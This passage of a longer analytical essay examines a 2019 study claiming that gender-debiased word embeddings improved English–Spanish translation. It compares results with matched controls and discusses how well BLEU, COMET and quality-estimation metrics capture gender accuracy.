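Each debiased system therefore has a matched control, an otherwise identical system with ordinary GloVe vectors in place of the debiased ones. The match isn't perfect. Hard debiasing rescales all vectors to length 1, and the paper doesn't mention whether the ordinary GloVe vectors also had length 1. GN-GloVe vectors come from a separate training run with a different loss, so they may differ from GloVe vectors in ways unrelated to gender. Still, the control is a much better comparison than the baseline, which has no pre-trained vectors.

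The vectors continued to change while the translation model trained, so debiasing set only their starting values. Training on 16.6 million sentence pairs could have restored the gender associations. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà did not report how much gender information the vectors contained after training, so it's unknown whether the finished "debiased" systems still had debiased embeddings.

It's also unclear how directly debiasing the decoder could affect the choice of gender. The researchers describe changing the layers where words enter the encoder and the decoder, but they don't mention the output table. If that table was separate, debiased vectors in the decoder could influence the choice between a masculine and a feminine word only indirectly, through the decoder state.

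### The news test and the Occupations test

To measure translation quality, Escudé Font and Costa-jussà computed BLEU on newstest2013, a standard set of 3,000 sentences from news articles.

To measure gender bias, they wrote their own test. It grew out of an example in which a system translates "She works in a hospital, my friend is a nurse" with "amiga", a female friend, but switches to "amigo", a male friend, when the friend is a doctor. The Occupations test turns this into a pattern:

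"I've known Mary for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk."

Other versions replace "Mary" with "John", "her" or "him". The occupations come from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics list that Prates and colleagues prepared for their study of Google Translate. The score is the percentage of sentences in which the system translates "friend" with the right gender.

The paper reports a test of about 1,000 sentences. This is probably the number for each version rather than the total, because several scores are 99.9%, and one error in 250 sentences would lower a score to 99.6%.

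The pattern relies on Mary and "my friend" being the same person. Most readers would probably understand it that way, but the grammar doesn't require it, and the researchers don't report checking this with human readers.

The table shows the results of both tests. The last two columns give the share of sentences translated with "amiga", the correct choice when the sentence contains "her" or "Mary".

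| Starting vectors | Place | BLEU | BLEU compared with GloVe in the same place | "Amiga" for "her" | "Amiga" for "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 29.78 | – | 99.8% | 69.5% |
| GloVe | Encoder | 30.21 | – | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| GloVe | Decoder | 30.24 | – | 95.0% | 4.0% |
| GloVe | Both | 30.62 | – | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | Encoder | 30.16 | −0.05 | 100.0% | 99.5% |
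| Hard-debiased GloVe | Decoder | 30.09 | −0.15 | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | Both | 29.95 | −0.67 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| GN-GloVe | Encoder | 29.12 | −1.09 | 100.0% | 7.7% |
| GN-GloVe | Decoder | 30.13 | −0.11 | 97.2% | 51.8% |
| GN-GloVe | Both | 30.74 | +0.12 | 99.6% | 56.4% |

For "him" and "John", every system wrote "amigo" at least 99.9% of the time. These scores are not very informative, because a system that always wrote "amigo" would get 100%. The system with GloVe vectors in the encoder nearly did this.

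### Where the BLEU gain came from

The gain of "up to one BLEU point" is the difference between the best system, which had GN-GloVe vectors on both sides, and the baseline. But the system with ordinary GloVe vectors on both sides scored almost as high, so the gain has two parts:

30.74 − 29.78 = (30.62 − 29.78) + (30.74 − 30.62) = 0.84 + 0.12

Starting from pre-trained vectors accounts for 0.84 points, or seven-eighths of the gain. Only the remaining 0.12 can be due to debiasing.

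A difference of 0.12 is small, about 0.4% of 30.62. BLEU rises by 0.4% if the number of matching word sequences of each length rises by 0.4% and nothing else changes. The Spanish side of the news test has about 71,000 words. If 40,000 of the system's words matched the reference, a 0.4% rise would mean about 160 more matching words across 3,000 sentences.

This is also the only one of the six comparisons in which the debiased system scored higher than its control. In the other five, it scored between 0.05 and 1.09 BLEU points lower. On average, debiasing lowered BLEU by 0.33 points (0.29 for hard debiasing and 0.36 for GN-GloVe).

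The biggest loss, 1.09 points for GN-GloVe in the encoder, is larger than the headline gain of 0.96 and puts that system 0.66 points below even the baseline. Taking the gain as evidence that debiasing improves translation would also mean taking this loss as evidence that it makes translation worse.

However, neither conclusion is reliable. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà report a single score for each system, with no repeated runs or significance tests. Retraining the same network with a different random seed usually changes the score slightly, and these data don't show by how much.

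Even five losses in six comparisons are weak evidence. If debiasing had no effect and each comparison were equally likely to go either way, at least five losses would occur about 11% of the time (7 in 64). The comparisons also aren't independent. Each GloVe system is the control for two debiased ones, so one lucky GloVe run would make both look worse. The average also depends heavily on the loss of 1.09 points, without which it shrinks from 0.33 to 0.17.

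The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that debiasing raised BLEU, and only weak evidence that it lowered it.

### Why pre-trained vectors can raise BLEU

Pre-trained vectors can improve translation for reasons unrelated to gender. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà explain the gains from pre-trained vectors by citing Qi, Sachan and colleagues (2018), who studied such gains in detail in *When and Why are Pre-trained Word Embeddings Useful for Neural Machine Translation?*

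Qi and colleagues trained small models to translate TED talk transcripts from six languages into English. Some models started with random vectors and others with vectors pre-trained on Wikipedia. For Portuguese, Turkish and Russian, the three languages with the most data, pre-trained vectors on the source side raised BLEU by 2.7 to 4.1 points. On the target side alone, they changed it by at most 0.2 points. The source-side gain was largest for Galician, where BLEU rose from 2.2 to 13.2. None of the experiments used debiased vectors.

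The Portuguese system with pre-trained vectors translated words of all frequencies more accurately, and rare words improved most. This makes sense because training rarely adjusts the vector of a rare word, so a vector that starts out random stays largely random. A pre-trained vector already lies close to those of similar words, so the model can treat the rare word much as it treats them.

The gain was likely to be smaller in the English–Spanish experiment because its systems had about 80 times as many sentence pairs as the largest training set Qi and colleagues used, which had 208,106. Qi and colleagues also found that pre-training helped most when the system without it was poor, with a BLEU score of about 3 or 4, whereas the English–Spanish baseline already scored 29.78.

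The English–Spanish vectors also came from the same text as the translation model, whereas the TED models' vectors drew on Wikipedia, which added information about words that the talks lacked. Ding and Duh (2018), in *How Do Source-side Monolingual Word Embeddings Impact Neural Machine Translation?*, concluded that pre-trained source vectors help most when translated text is scarce or when extra text on the same subject is available. Neither condition held in the English–Spanish experiment, which is consistent with the small gains from ordinary GloVe vectors, between 0.43 and 0.84 points.

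The results differ in one respect. GloVe vectors helped about equally in the encoder (0.43 points) and the decoder (0.46), while Qi and colleagues found almost no benefit on the target side. This may be because they translated into English rather than Spanish, but with one run per system, the difference could also be due to chance.

### The gender results

The baseline already translated 99.8% of the "her" sentences correctly, which left almost no room for improvement. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà report a 30-percentage-point improvement on the "Mary" sentences, where the score rose from 69.5% for the baseline to 100% with hard-debiased vectors on both sides.

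Most of this improvement, like most of the BLEU gain, occurred without debiasing. Ordinary GloVe vectors on both sides reached 90.0%, a gain of 20.5 of the 30.5 points, and hard debiasing added the other 10.

The example translations suggest why "Mary" is harder than "her". In Spanish, "I've known her for a long time" becomes "La conozco desde hace mucho tiempo", so the decoder has already written the feminine "la" when it gets to "friend". "I've known Mary for a long time" becomes "Conozco a Mary desde hace mucho tiempo", where the name is the only clue to the friend's gender. A system can fail these sentences just because it doesn't associate "Mary" strongly enough with women. The test also uses only one woman's name, so the results might not hold for other names.

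No debiased system achieved both of the headline results:

- The system with the highest BLEU score, GN-GloVe on both sides, got only 56.4% of the "Mary" sentences right. This is 13.1 points below the baseline and 33.6 points below its matched control.
- The system that got every "Mary" sentence right, hard-debiased GloVe on both sides, had a BLEU score of 29.95. This is only 0.17 points above the baseline, and 0.67 points below its matched control.

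Ordinary GloVe vectors on both sides arguably gave the best overall result, with a BLEU score of 30.62, 100% on "her" and 90.0% on "Mary". Only three of the nine systems with pre-trained vectors, including this one, beat the baseline on "Mary".

### Large swings between similar systems

Some debiased systems differed greatly from their controls. The system with ordinary GloVe vectors in its encoder never used "amiga" for Mary, while the one with hard-debiased vectors there used it 99.5% of the time. Their BLEU scores differed by only 0.05 points. Taken alone, this result would suggest that debiasing works very well.

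But other comparisons had the opposite result. In the decoder, hard debiasing lowered the score for "her" from 95.0% to 12.0% and the score for "Mary" from 4.0% to zero. GN-GloVe raised the "Mary" score from 4.0% to 51.8% in the decoder, but lowered it from 90.0% to 56.4% when used in both the encoder and decoder. Across the six comparisons, the "Mary" score rose four times and fell twice. The "her" score rose three times and fell three times, though two of those drops were tiny.

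The system with ordinary GloVe vectors in both the encoder and decoder got 90.0% of the "Mary" sentences right. It started with the same English vectors as the system with GloVe vectors only in the encoder, which did badly, so that system's poor result was probably not due to stereotypes in the English vectors overwhelming the context.

The system with hard-debiased vectors only in the decoder did poorly, but the system with them on both sides started with the same Spanish vectors and scored 100%. This makes it less likely that the poor result came from hard debiasing removing gender information that Spanish needs for agreement.

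The encoder and decoder vectors may interact in some complicated way. A simpler explanation is that the score depends heavily on chance in training, so a second run of the same system might give a very different result. Repeated runs could have settled this.

The design of the test makes large swings more likely. All the "Mary" sentences are identical except for the occupation, so 1,000 sentences provide much less evidence than 1,000 different ones would. At the point where the decoder has to choose between "amiga" and "amigo", the ratio of their probabilities can be split into two parts:

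P("amiga") / P("amigo") = e^(m + s)

Here m is the part that is the same for every "Mary" sentence, and s is the part that depends on the occupation. If the system follows stereotypes, s is positive for an occupation such as nurse and negative for one such as mechanic.

Suppose that s ranges from −1 to 1 and that the system always picks the more likely word. If m is −1.5, it writes "amigo" in every sentence and scores 0%. If m is 1.5, it writes "amiga" in every sentence and scores 100%. The occupation has the same influence in both cases, and only the general preference for one gender differs.

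A score of 0% therefore shows a masculine default rather than occupational stereotypes, since the system treats all occupations alike. Similarly, a rise from 69.5% to 100% doesn't prove that debiasing weakened the stereotypes, because a stronger association between "Mary" and women would have the same effect. Comparing scores for stereotypically male and female occupations would help distinguish these explanations, at least for systems with intermediate scores, but Escudé Font and Costa-jussà do not give results by occupation.

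### "Friend" is easier to score than the occupation

Scoring the word "friend" is convenient because Spanish always distinguishes "amigo" from "amiga", whereas some occupation words, such as "contable" (accountant), have a single form for men and women. Stanovsky and colleagues mention "sastre" (tailor) as a word with no feminine form. But many occupations do have two forms, and a system can get "friend" right and the occupation wrong. For example, "Mi amiga trabaja como mecánico" describes a woman with the masculine word for a mechanic.

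Escudé Font and Costa-jussà judged the translations of occupations from examples rather than counts. They print all ten systems' translations of two sentences with "her", one about a refrigeration mechanic and one about a mine shuttle car operator. Only the system with GN-GloVe in both the encoder and decoder used the feminine "mecánica" and "operadora". The other nine used "mecánico". For the operator, six used "operador" and three left an English word in the translation. The system with GloVe in the encoder translated the mine shuttle as a space shuttle.

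The researchers say GN-GloVe on both sides also did better on other technical occupations, such as criminal investigator and heating mechanic. This is the study's most encouraging evidence for debiasing, because the matched control used masculine or untranslated words in both printed examples. Without counts, though, readers can't tell how often the difference occurred.

One of the examples also conflicts with the reported scores. The system with hard-debiased vectors in the encoder reportedly wrote "amiga" in 100.0% of the "her" sentences, but its printed translation about the refrigeration mechanic has "amigo". The system with ordinary GloVe vectors in the encoder has "amiga" in the same example, although it reportedly used that word in only 2.6% of the sentences. The two translations may have been swapped, which would explain the conflict.

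In *Investigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Luccioli, Dolei and Xausa (2020) used the same sentence pattern for translation into Italian and did count the occupations. They tested DeepL and Google Translate in September 2019 and checked the translations of 38 occupations by hand. For "him", both systems got 97.4% of the occupations right, missing only "nurse". For "her", DeepL got 84.2% right and Google 39.5%.

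Google's 39.5% corresponds to 15 occupations. The words for "my friend" agreed in gender with the occupation in only two of these 15 translations. So a system can also get the occupation right but "friend" wrong, and a score for one word does not reliably predict the score for the other.

Small changes to the pattern also had large effects. When Luccioli and colleagues changed "my friend" to "my beautiful friend", Google's score on occupations for "her" doubled to 78.9%, while DeepL's score for "him" fell from 97.4% to 55.3%. Results from one fixed pattern may therefore not carry over to other sentences.

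Results on WinoMT are another reason to be cautious about the baseline's 99.8% on "her". In the same year, Stanovsky and colleagues found that four commercial systems got between 45.6% and 59.4% of genders right on WinoMT in Spanish. The scores aren't directly comparable because the systems were different, but WinoMT is also a harder test, because most of its sentences mention a second person and the score depends on the occupation word. In one example, Google Translate correctly wrote "ella" (she) but called the same person "el panadero", a male baker. A system could make errors like this and still score almost perfectly on the "her" sentences of the Occupations test.

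### How the authors and later papers described the results

The paper's main text is more cautious than its abstract. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà write that the BLEU scores "do not differ much", and they emphasize that debiasing does not reduce translation quality. They conclude that they are equalizing the translation "while keeping its quality".

This is true of five of the six debiased systems when they are compared with the baseline, all except GN-GloVe in the encoder. Compared with the matched controls, the debiased systems mostly scored a little lower, though possibly by chance. The conclusion also contains a stronger claim, that BLEU is "slightly better for the debiased models", but this is true in only one of the six comparisons.

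Later surveys repeated the one-point gain without mentioning the system with ordinary GloVe vectors. According to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019), debiasing methods reduced the bias and also "boosted the performance" of the system by one BLEU point. A reader would naturally conclude that removing the bias improved the translations, and that a single system showed both improvements.

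Bansal (2022), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing*, also reports a one-point BLEU improvement and a "huge improvement" on the gender test. Bansal concludes more modestly from the BLEU score that debiased embeddings do not make translation worse. This is closer to what Escudé Font and Costa-jussà emphasized, but it still relies on a comparison with the baseline.

Other papers described the study more carefully. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022) credits the method with reducing gender bias "on some examples" and makes no claim about BLEU. Luccioli and colleagues likewise mention only that gender accuracy improved with debiased embeddings. Whether it improved depends on the system, since four of the six debiased systems did worse than the baseline on the "Mary" sentences.

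## Can BLEU show whether a translation system has become fairer?

In the 2019 English–Spanish study, the best debiased system scored 0.96 BLEU points above the baseline and 0.12 above its matched control. These gains are easier to interpret if we know how many gender corrections would produce them and how much BLEU varies for other reasons.

### One wrong gender in one sentence

Suppose the reference is "La conozco desde hace mucho tiempo, mi amiga trabaja como contable." ("I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accountant"). A system produces the same sentence but writes "amigo" instead of "amiga". If the comma and the period count as words, the sentence has 13 words. The error breaks every sequence that contains it, which leaves 12 of 13 single words, 10 of 12 two-word sequences, 8 of 11 three-word sequences and 6 of 10 four-word sequences:

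BLEU = 100 × (12/13 × 10/12 × 8/11 × 6/10)^(1/4) ≈ 76

The wrong gender lowers the BLEU score by 24 points, to 76. Writing "bastante tiempo" (quite a while) instead of "mucho tiempo" is harmless but lowers it by the same amount. Mistranslating "accountant" as "camarera" (waitress) instead of "contable" lowers it only to 84, because the word is near the end of the sentence and fewer word sequences contain it. A change in BLEU therefore doesn't show whether the system improved its handling of gender or something else.

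### One corrected word in 3,000 sentences

The Spanish side of the study's 3,000-sentence news test has about 71,000 words. If a system matches the reference on 60% of single words, 37% of two-word sequences, 24% of three-word sequences and 16% of four-word sequences, its BLEU score with no brevity penalty is 30.4, close to the scores in the 2019 study. Each sentence has one fewer two-word sequence than it has words, two fewer three-word sequences and three fewer four-word sequences, so the system has about 42,600, 25,160, 15,600 and 9,920 matches, respectively.

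Correcting one word adds at most one, two, three and four matches of these lengths. Because BLEU is a geometric mean of four precisions, it rises by about a quarter of the sum of the proportional increases:

rise ≈ (30.4 / 4) × (1/42,600 + 2/25,160 + 3/15,600 + 4/9,920) ≈ 0.005

Even if all the words around each correction already match the reference, raising BLEU by one point takes about 190 corrected words. If a corrected word is only as likely as any other matching word to have matching neighbors, it adds about 0.002 points.

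| BLEU gain | Corrected words needed, best case | Corrected words needed, average surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23 | 60 |
| 0.96 | 180 | 490 |
| 1.00 | 190 | 510 |

The earlier estimate of 160 extra matching words for a gain of 0.12 assumed that matches of every length increase by the same percentage, as they might if whole phrases improved. Neighboring words share many of the longer sequences, so correcting them adds less per word than correcting scattered words. For example, changing the gender of "el doctor cansado" to "la doctora cansada" corrects three words in a row and adds at most 0.009, while three scattered corrections could add up to 0.015.

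A gain of 0.12 could come from correcting the gender of about two dozen words, or from correcting two dozen other words. A gain of 0.96 would take at least 180 gender corrections, which is a lot for a news test. In *The Gender-GAP Pipeline*, Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023) counted nouns such as "woman" and "mother" in a different news test, NTREX. Averaged over languages, the feminine nouns on their list made up 0.18% of the words, or about 130 in a text of 71,000. The list leaves out occupations, articles and adjectives, so the total number of words that mark a woman's gender is higher. But a system would have to start with a large share of them wrong to gain a whole point by correcting them.

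### Chance differences between scores

One source of chance differences in BLEU is the choice of test sentences. Researchers usually check for this with a paired bootstrap test. They draw 3,000 sentences at random from the test set, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and compute both systems' BLEU scores on this sample. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If the same system wins in nearly every sample, they call the difference statistically significant.

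A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) showed that adding test sentences makes the same score difference more significant. With a big enough test set, even a gain of 0.12 could be statistically significant.

Training also introduces chance variation. A bootstrap test compares two trained systems, so it can't show whether one is better because of its debiased vectors or a lucky random seed. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) advise caution about small gains for this reason in *To Ship or Not to Ship*.

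The lack of repeated runs in the 2019 study matters because a small BLEU gain could come from retraining alone. If retraining the same system changed its BLEU score with a standard deviation of 0.2, two runs would differ by at least 0.12 about two-thirds of the time. Showing that a gain of 0.12 was real would then take about 22 runs of each system.

A difference of 0.96 points would be very unlikely between two such runs. But the headline result is the gap between the baseline and the best of nine other systems. If all ten were equally good, the best of the nine would still beat the baseline by about 0.3 points on average.

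Tokenization, the way a program splits text into words, also affects BLEU. If the comma and the period in the example sentence stay attached to the words before them, the sentence has 11 words instead of 13. The same gender error then gives a score of 70 instead of 76. Within one study this is usually a minor problem, because the same program splits every system's output. It matters more when comparing scores from different papers, which is why many researchers now use a standard program called SacreBLEU.

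### How often people agree with BLEU

People may not see even a real BLEU gain as an improvement. In a 2021 study, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues compared automatic scores with 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 translation systems. Bilingual raters scored each translation from 0 to 100 against the source, without seeing a reference translation. For 3,344 pairs of systems, the researchers checked whether the system with the higher BLEU score was also the one the raters preferred.

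BLEU and the raters agreed on which system was better in 74.6% of pairs, and in 83.4% of the pairs for which a bootstrap test found a significant BLEU difference. In 203 pairs, the raters had a statistically significant preference for the system with the lower BLEU score. The median BLEU difference in these pairs was 1.3 points, which is larger than the main gain reported in the 2019 study.

The 2024 study extended the data to 6,530 pairs and asked how agreement depends on the size of the difference. The researchers sorted the pairs by BLEU difference, measured agreement among the 300 pairs closest to each value, and fitted a smooth curve:

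| BLEU difference | Estimated agreement with human raters |
|---|---|
| 0.27 | 50% |
| 0.78 | 60% |
| 1.06 | 65% |
| 2.34 | 80% |
| 3.35 | 85% |

On this curve, a BLEU difference of 0.12 predicts the raters' preference no better than chance, and a difference of 0.96 corresponds to about 63% agreement. These averages probably understate the agreement for the 2019 study, since they mix two kinds of comparison. For a gain of 2 points, agreement was about 90% when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% when the systems were unrelated. The 2019 systems were closely related, since they differed only in their starting vectors. But the raters judged overall quality, so a preference for the system with the higher BLEU score wouldn't show that it makes fewer gender errors.

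### Same BLEU, different gender accuracy

*Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) provides direct evidence that BLEU and gender accuracy can diverge. Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues trained Transformers for English–Spanish and English–German, then applied common techniques for making them faster. They measured BLEU on standard test sets and gender accuracy on SimpleGEN, a set of short sentences that clearly state a person's gender. The set includes pro-stereotypical sentences, such as "My mother is a nurse", and anti-stereotypical ones, such as "My sister is a physician". They used a dictionary of masculine and feminine occupation words to judge whether each translation was correct.

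The results are averages over three training runs with different random seeds:

| System | BLEU | Accuracy, pro-stereotypical | Accuracy, anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English–German** | | | |
| Baseline | 27.2 | 67.7% | 39.7% |
| Average attention | 27.1 | 68.5% | 33.0% |
| All speed-ups combined | 24.7 | 61.0% | 23.3% |
| **English–Spanish** | | | |
| Baseline | 33.2 | 80.9% | 44.2% |
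| Greedy search | 32.7 | 79.5% | 44.9% |
| 8-bit numbers | 32.7 | 79.8% | 41.4% |
| Smaller decoder | 32.7 | 77.7% | 38.7% |
| All speed-ups combined | 31.1 | 73.1% | 34.9% |

Average attention replaces part of the decoder's attention mechanism with a plain average over the words written so far. In German, this lowered accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences by 6.7 percentage points and raised it slightly on pro-stereotypical ones, but BLEU fell by only 0.1 points. Someone who looked only at BLEU would have concluded that the change did almost no harm.

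The three Spanish systems with a BLEU score of 32.7 also differed in their accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences, which ranged from 38.7% to 44.9%. One uses greedy search, which keeps only the most likely next word at each step. Another stores each of the model's numbers in 8 bits, and the third has two decoder layers instead of six. The system with greedy search was slightly more accurate on these sentences than the baseline, although its BLEU score was half a point lower.

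With all the speed-ups combined, the German system's accuracy on women in stereotypically male occupations fell from 31.6% to 14.8%. Renduchintala and colleagues found that BLEU and accuracy on pro-stereotypical sentences fell by similar percentages, while accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences fell much more. They concluded that BLEU on a typical test reflects only the stereotypical cases.

This conclusion holds better for German than for Spanish. In German, the combined speed-ups lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points on pro-stereotypical sentences and 16.4 on anti-stereotypical ones. In Spanish, the losses were fairly similar, at 7.8 and 9.3 points. They differ more relative to starting accuracy, which was much lower on anti-stereotypical sentences. The study didn't test debiased embeddings, but if gender accuracy can fall by several points while BLEU barely changes, it could presumably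 also rise without affecting BLEU.

### References that favor masculine forms

BLEU treats the reference as correct even when the source leaves a person's gender open. For example, an English headline in NTREX is about a shark injuring a "13-year-old", who is "un niño" (a boy) in the Spanish reference. A system that writes "una niña" (a girl) loses points even though that fits the English equally well.

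These masculine choices are common enough to change the balance of a test set. In FLORES, a test set based on Wikipedia, the counts by Muller and colleagues work out to about 28 feminine and 15 masculine nouns for people in the English text. The Spanish translation has 28 feminine and 54 masculine. Some of the increase reflects ordinary Spanish usage, because a masculine plural such as "padres" can mean either "fathers" or "parents". But whatever the reason for the imbalance, a system that defaults to the masculine will match such a reference more often. In NTREX, masculine nouns outnumbered feminine ones in 30 of 45 languages, including Spanish. Muller and colleagues did not analyze the news test from the 2019 study.

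Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Holistic Bias*, measured how much the reference translation affects the score when every sentence is about people. They used NLLB-200, an open translation model, to translate 325 English sentences such as "I'm an alcoholic" into 26 languages. They then scored the same translations against masculine references and against feminine ones, using spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words.

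On average, the translations scored more than 8 points higher against the masculine references than against the feminine ones. The difference was 22.6 points for Spanish and 26.4 for Arabic. Accepting either gender as correct raised the average score by only 0.7 points compared with using masculine references alone, because the model rarely produced feminine forms.

The test has some flaws. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024) points out that "I am a wealthy person" can only be "Soy una persona rica" in Spanish, because "persona" is always grammatically feminine. The feminine form in that sentence is not evidence about the model's preferences. Such cases can't explain a large gap in favor of the masculine, though.

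*Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) gave the same sentences to a model instructed to produce a particular gender. BLEU fell steeply when the researchers swapped the masculine and feminine references. BLEU can therefore measure gender differences if the test consists of sentences about people and has a reference for each gender, but a general news test meets neither condition.

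On a news test, a fairer system could score lower if the reference translation favors masculine forms. Suppose the test contains 200 words for which the source leaves the gender open, and the reference uses the masculine for 160 of them. A system that always chooses the masculine matches 160, while one that chooses each gender half the time matches about 100. This 60-word difference can change the score by up to 0.3 BLEU points, more than twice the gain of the best debiased system in 2019 over its matched control.

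### COMET and other learned metrics

COMET is a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation. It takes the source sentence, the translation and usually a reference, and processes them with a language model that its developers trained further on human ratings. Because it doesn't count exact matches, it can give a good score to a synonym or a paraphrase. In the 2021 comparison with human raters, COMET's scores matched the raters' choice of the better system in 83.4% of system pairs, almost 9 percentage points more than BLEU's. The figure for a version that doesn't use references was 83.2%.

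COMET is therefore a better measure of overall quality, but it does not test gender accuracy. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* reports that COMET rankings of translation models agree only partly with rankings by gender accuracy.

COMET scores also depend on the gender of the reference. In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) used the translation model TowerInstruct to translate sentences that left gender open. The same translations scored 88.45 against masculine references and 86.73 against feminine ones, a gap of 1.72 points. By the estimates in the 2024 study of score differences, a smaller gap of 1.53 points on this version of COMET is enough for 95% agreement with human raters about which of two systems is better.

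Quality estimation metrics avoid this problem because they rate a translation against its source, without a reference. But a metric trained on human ratings can become biased toward one gender. Zaranis and colleagues tested 11 such metrics, including several from the COMET family, on pairs of human translations that differ only in gender. When the source didn't specify a gender, most of the metrics scored the masculine version higher.

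When the source stated the gender, CometKiwi 22, a reference-free member of the COMET family, chose the translation with the wrong gender in 11% of cases. It made 1.7 times as many errors for women as for men. CometKiwi 23 XXL, a larger model from 2023, was wrong in 7% of cases and made slightly fewer errors for women than for men.

Large language models did worse as judges. When the only clue to gender was in the preceding sentence, GPT-4o gave the right and wrong versions the same score 38% of the time, and the smaller model Mistral 7B did so 85% of the time. Mistral seemed almost unbiased on gender-open sentences largely because its scores hardly depended on gender.

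These preferences can feed back into translation systems, because developers use quality estimation to choose training data. In one English–Italian example, a cutoff of 0.8 on CometKiwi 23 XXL kept 75% of the masculine translations but only 63% of the equally valid feminine ones. The same metric had looked fairest when the source stated the gender.

Developers also use such metrics to choose the best of several candidate translations. When Zaranis and colleagues used CometKiwi 22 to pick among 50 candidates from TowerInstruct, the COMET score rose by about 0.9 points and the translations became slightly more masculine. With CometKiwi 23 XXL, the score also rose, but the translations became slightly less masculine. So a higher COMET score, like a higher BLEU score, can accompany either more or less gender bias.

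Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, tried to correct these metrics. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model looks for words in the source that state a person's gender or leave it open.
2. It rewrites the translation with other genders.
3. An ordinary quality estimation metric scores all the versions, and the language model separately rates the original with the alternatives in view.
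4. A formula combines the metric's score for the original, q, with the language model's rating, u:

   final score = (1 − w)q + wu, where w = B / (1 + B)

B measures how biased the metric appears to be on that sentence. If the source leaves the gender open, B is five times the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the versions. If the source states the gender, B depends on how much higher the metric scores a version with the wrong gender than the correct one. For example, if the masculine version of a gender-open sentence scores 0.85 and the feminine one 0.83, with the neutral version in between, then B is 0.1 and the language model's rating gets a weight of about 9%.

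For Spanish, the average ratio of feminine to masculine scores was 0.983 with CometKiwi 22 and 0.995 with FairQE, where 1 means equal treatment. When the source specified the gender, FairQE chose the right version for Hindi 74.0% of the time, compared with 55.3% for CometKiwi 22. For German, the figures were 99.7% for FairQE and 99.2% for CometKiwi 22.

FairQE also agreed better with human ratings of general quality than CometKiwi 22, but Jang and colleagues checked this only for English–German. A language model that looked for translation errors without any gender correction agreed with the ratings slightly better than FairQE. All the experiments used one small commercial language model, GPT-4.1 mini. The CometKiwi version of FairQE still scored gender-neutral translations below gendered ones when the source didn't specify gender.

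FairQE makes a quality score less biased, which should help developers who use such scores to select data or translations. But the score still doesn't measure a system's gender bias, because an average over a test set combines gender errors with every other kind of error, as BLEU does.

### The work of correcting a translation

Another way to judge a translation's quality is to measure how much work it leaves for the user. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) asked 88 people, most of them professional translators, to correct Google Translate output in Italian, Spanish and German. For each sentence, one participant made sure the translation referred to a woman and another made sure it referred to a man, so the difference in effort came mainly from gender.

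Participants took an average of 2 hours and 27 minutes to correct the feminine versions of a set of 250 sentences, 2.2 times as long as the 1 hour and 8 minutes they took for the masculine versions. The feminine versions also needed 3.2 times as many edits. Participants changed 221 of the 250 sentences in the feminine versions and 64 in the masculine versions.

The gap was smallest when the English stated the gender, but even then the feminine versions took 36% longer to correct than the masculine ones. The researchers estimated that, at typical rates, correcting the same Italian text would cost about €203 if it referred to women and €177 if it referred to men. If the translator charges by the word, the price is the same for both and the translator isn't paid for the extra time.

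These figures come from sentences that all require a choice of gender, like those in a biography or a CV, so the gap would be smaller in ordinary text. The translations given to participants also scored well on the usual measure, with COMET scores between 82.3 and 85.3.

Savoldi and colleagues then checked whether automatic scores could have predicted the extra work. For each sentence, they computed BLEU against a feminine and a masculine reference and correlated the difference in scores with the difference in human effort. The correlation was −0.19 for the number of edits and −0.18 for time. The negative sign is expected, because a better translation has a higher BLEU score and needs less work. But the BLEU difference accounts for less than 4% of the variation in extra effort between sentences. COMET's correlation with effort was even weaker.

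## Do other reported BLEU gains come from removing gender bias?

Two other studies report higher BLEU scores with debiased word embeddings, but neither is good evidence that removing gender bias improves translation. One reported gains of up to 1.62 points, but it used "bias" to mean a geometric flaw in the vectors, not a gender stereotype. The other used gender-debiased vectors, but scores fell in one translation direction, and the study had no matched control.

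### Hubs among word vectors

In *Debiasing Word Embeddings Improves Multimodal Machine Translation*, Hirasawa and Komachi (2019) studied systems that translate image captions with the help of the image. They wanted to remove hubness, a bias in which a few words are near neighbors of too many others. For example, the same word might be among the nearest neighbors of "nurse", "bridge" and "Tuesday".

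Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Localized Centering*, measured hubness by counting neighbors. For a vector x, N(x) is the number of other vectors that have x among their k nearest neighbors. The average of N is always k, but in a collection with hubs a few vectors have very high counts. The skewness of the counts measures how lopsided they are:

skewness = average of (N(x) − k)³ / σ³

where σ is the standard deviation of the counts. It is zero if the counts are spread symmetrically around k, and positive if there are hubs.

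Hubs tend to lie close to the average of their own neighbors. Hara and colleagues therefore corrected the similarity between a vector x and a query q as follows:

similarity = x · q − x · c(x)

where c(x) is the average of x's nearest neighbors. A hub gets a large deduction because x · c(x) is large. In an artificial collection of 10,000 vectors, this correction, called localized centering, reduced skewness from 5.88 to 0.33. Subtracting the average of the whole collection from every vector hardly helped (5.82).

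Hirasawa and Komachi adapted the method by changing the vectors themselves:

x′ = x − c(x)

with c(x) the average of the ten nearest neighbors. This is a different operation, and it can destroy much of a word's meaning. Suppose "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8) and its neighbors average (0.5, 0.8), while "plumber" is (0.8, −0.6) and its neighbors average (0.7, −0.6). The two words start out unrelated, with an inner product of zero. After the subtraction both are (0.1, 0), so a translation model could no longer tell them apart.

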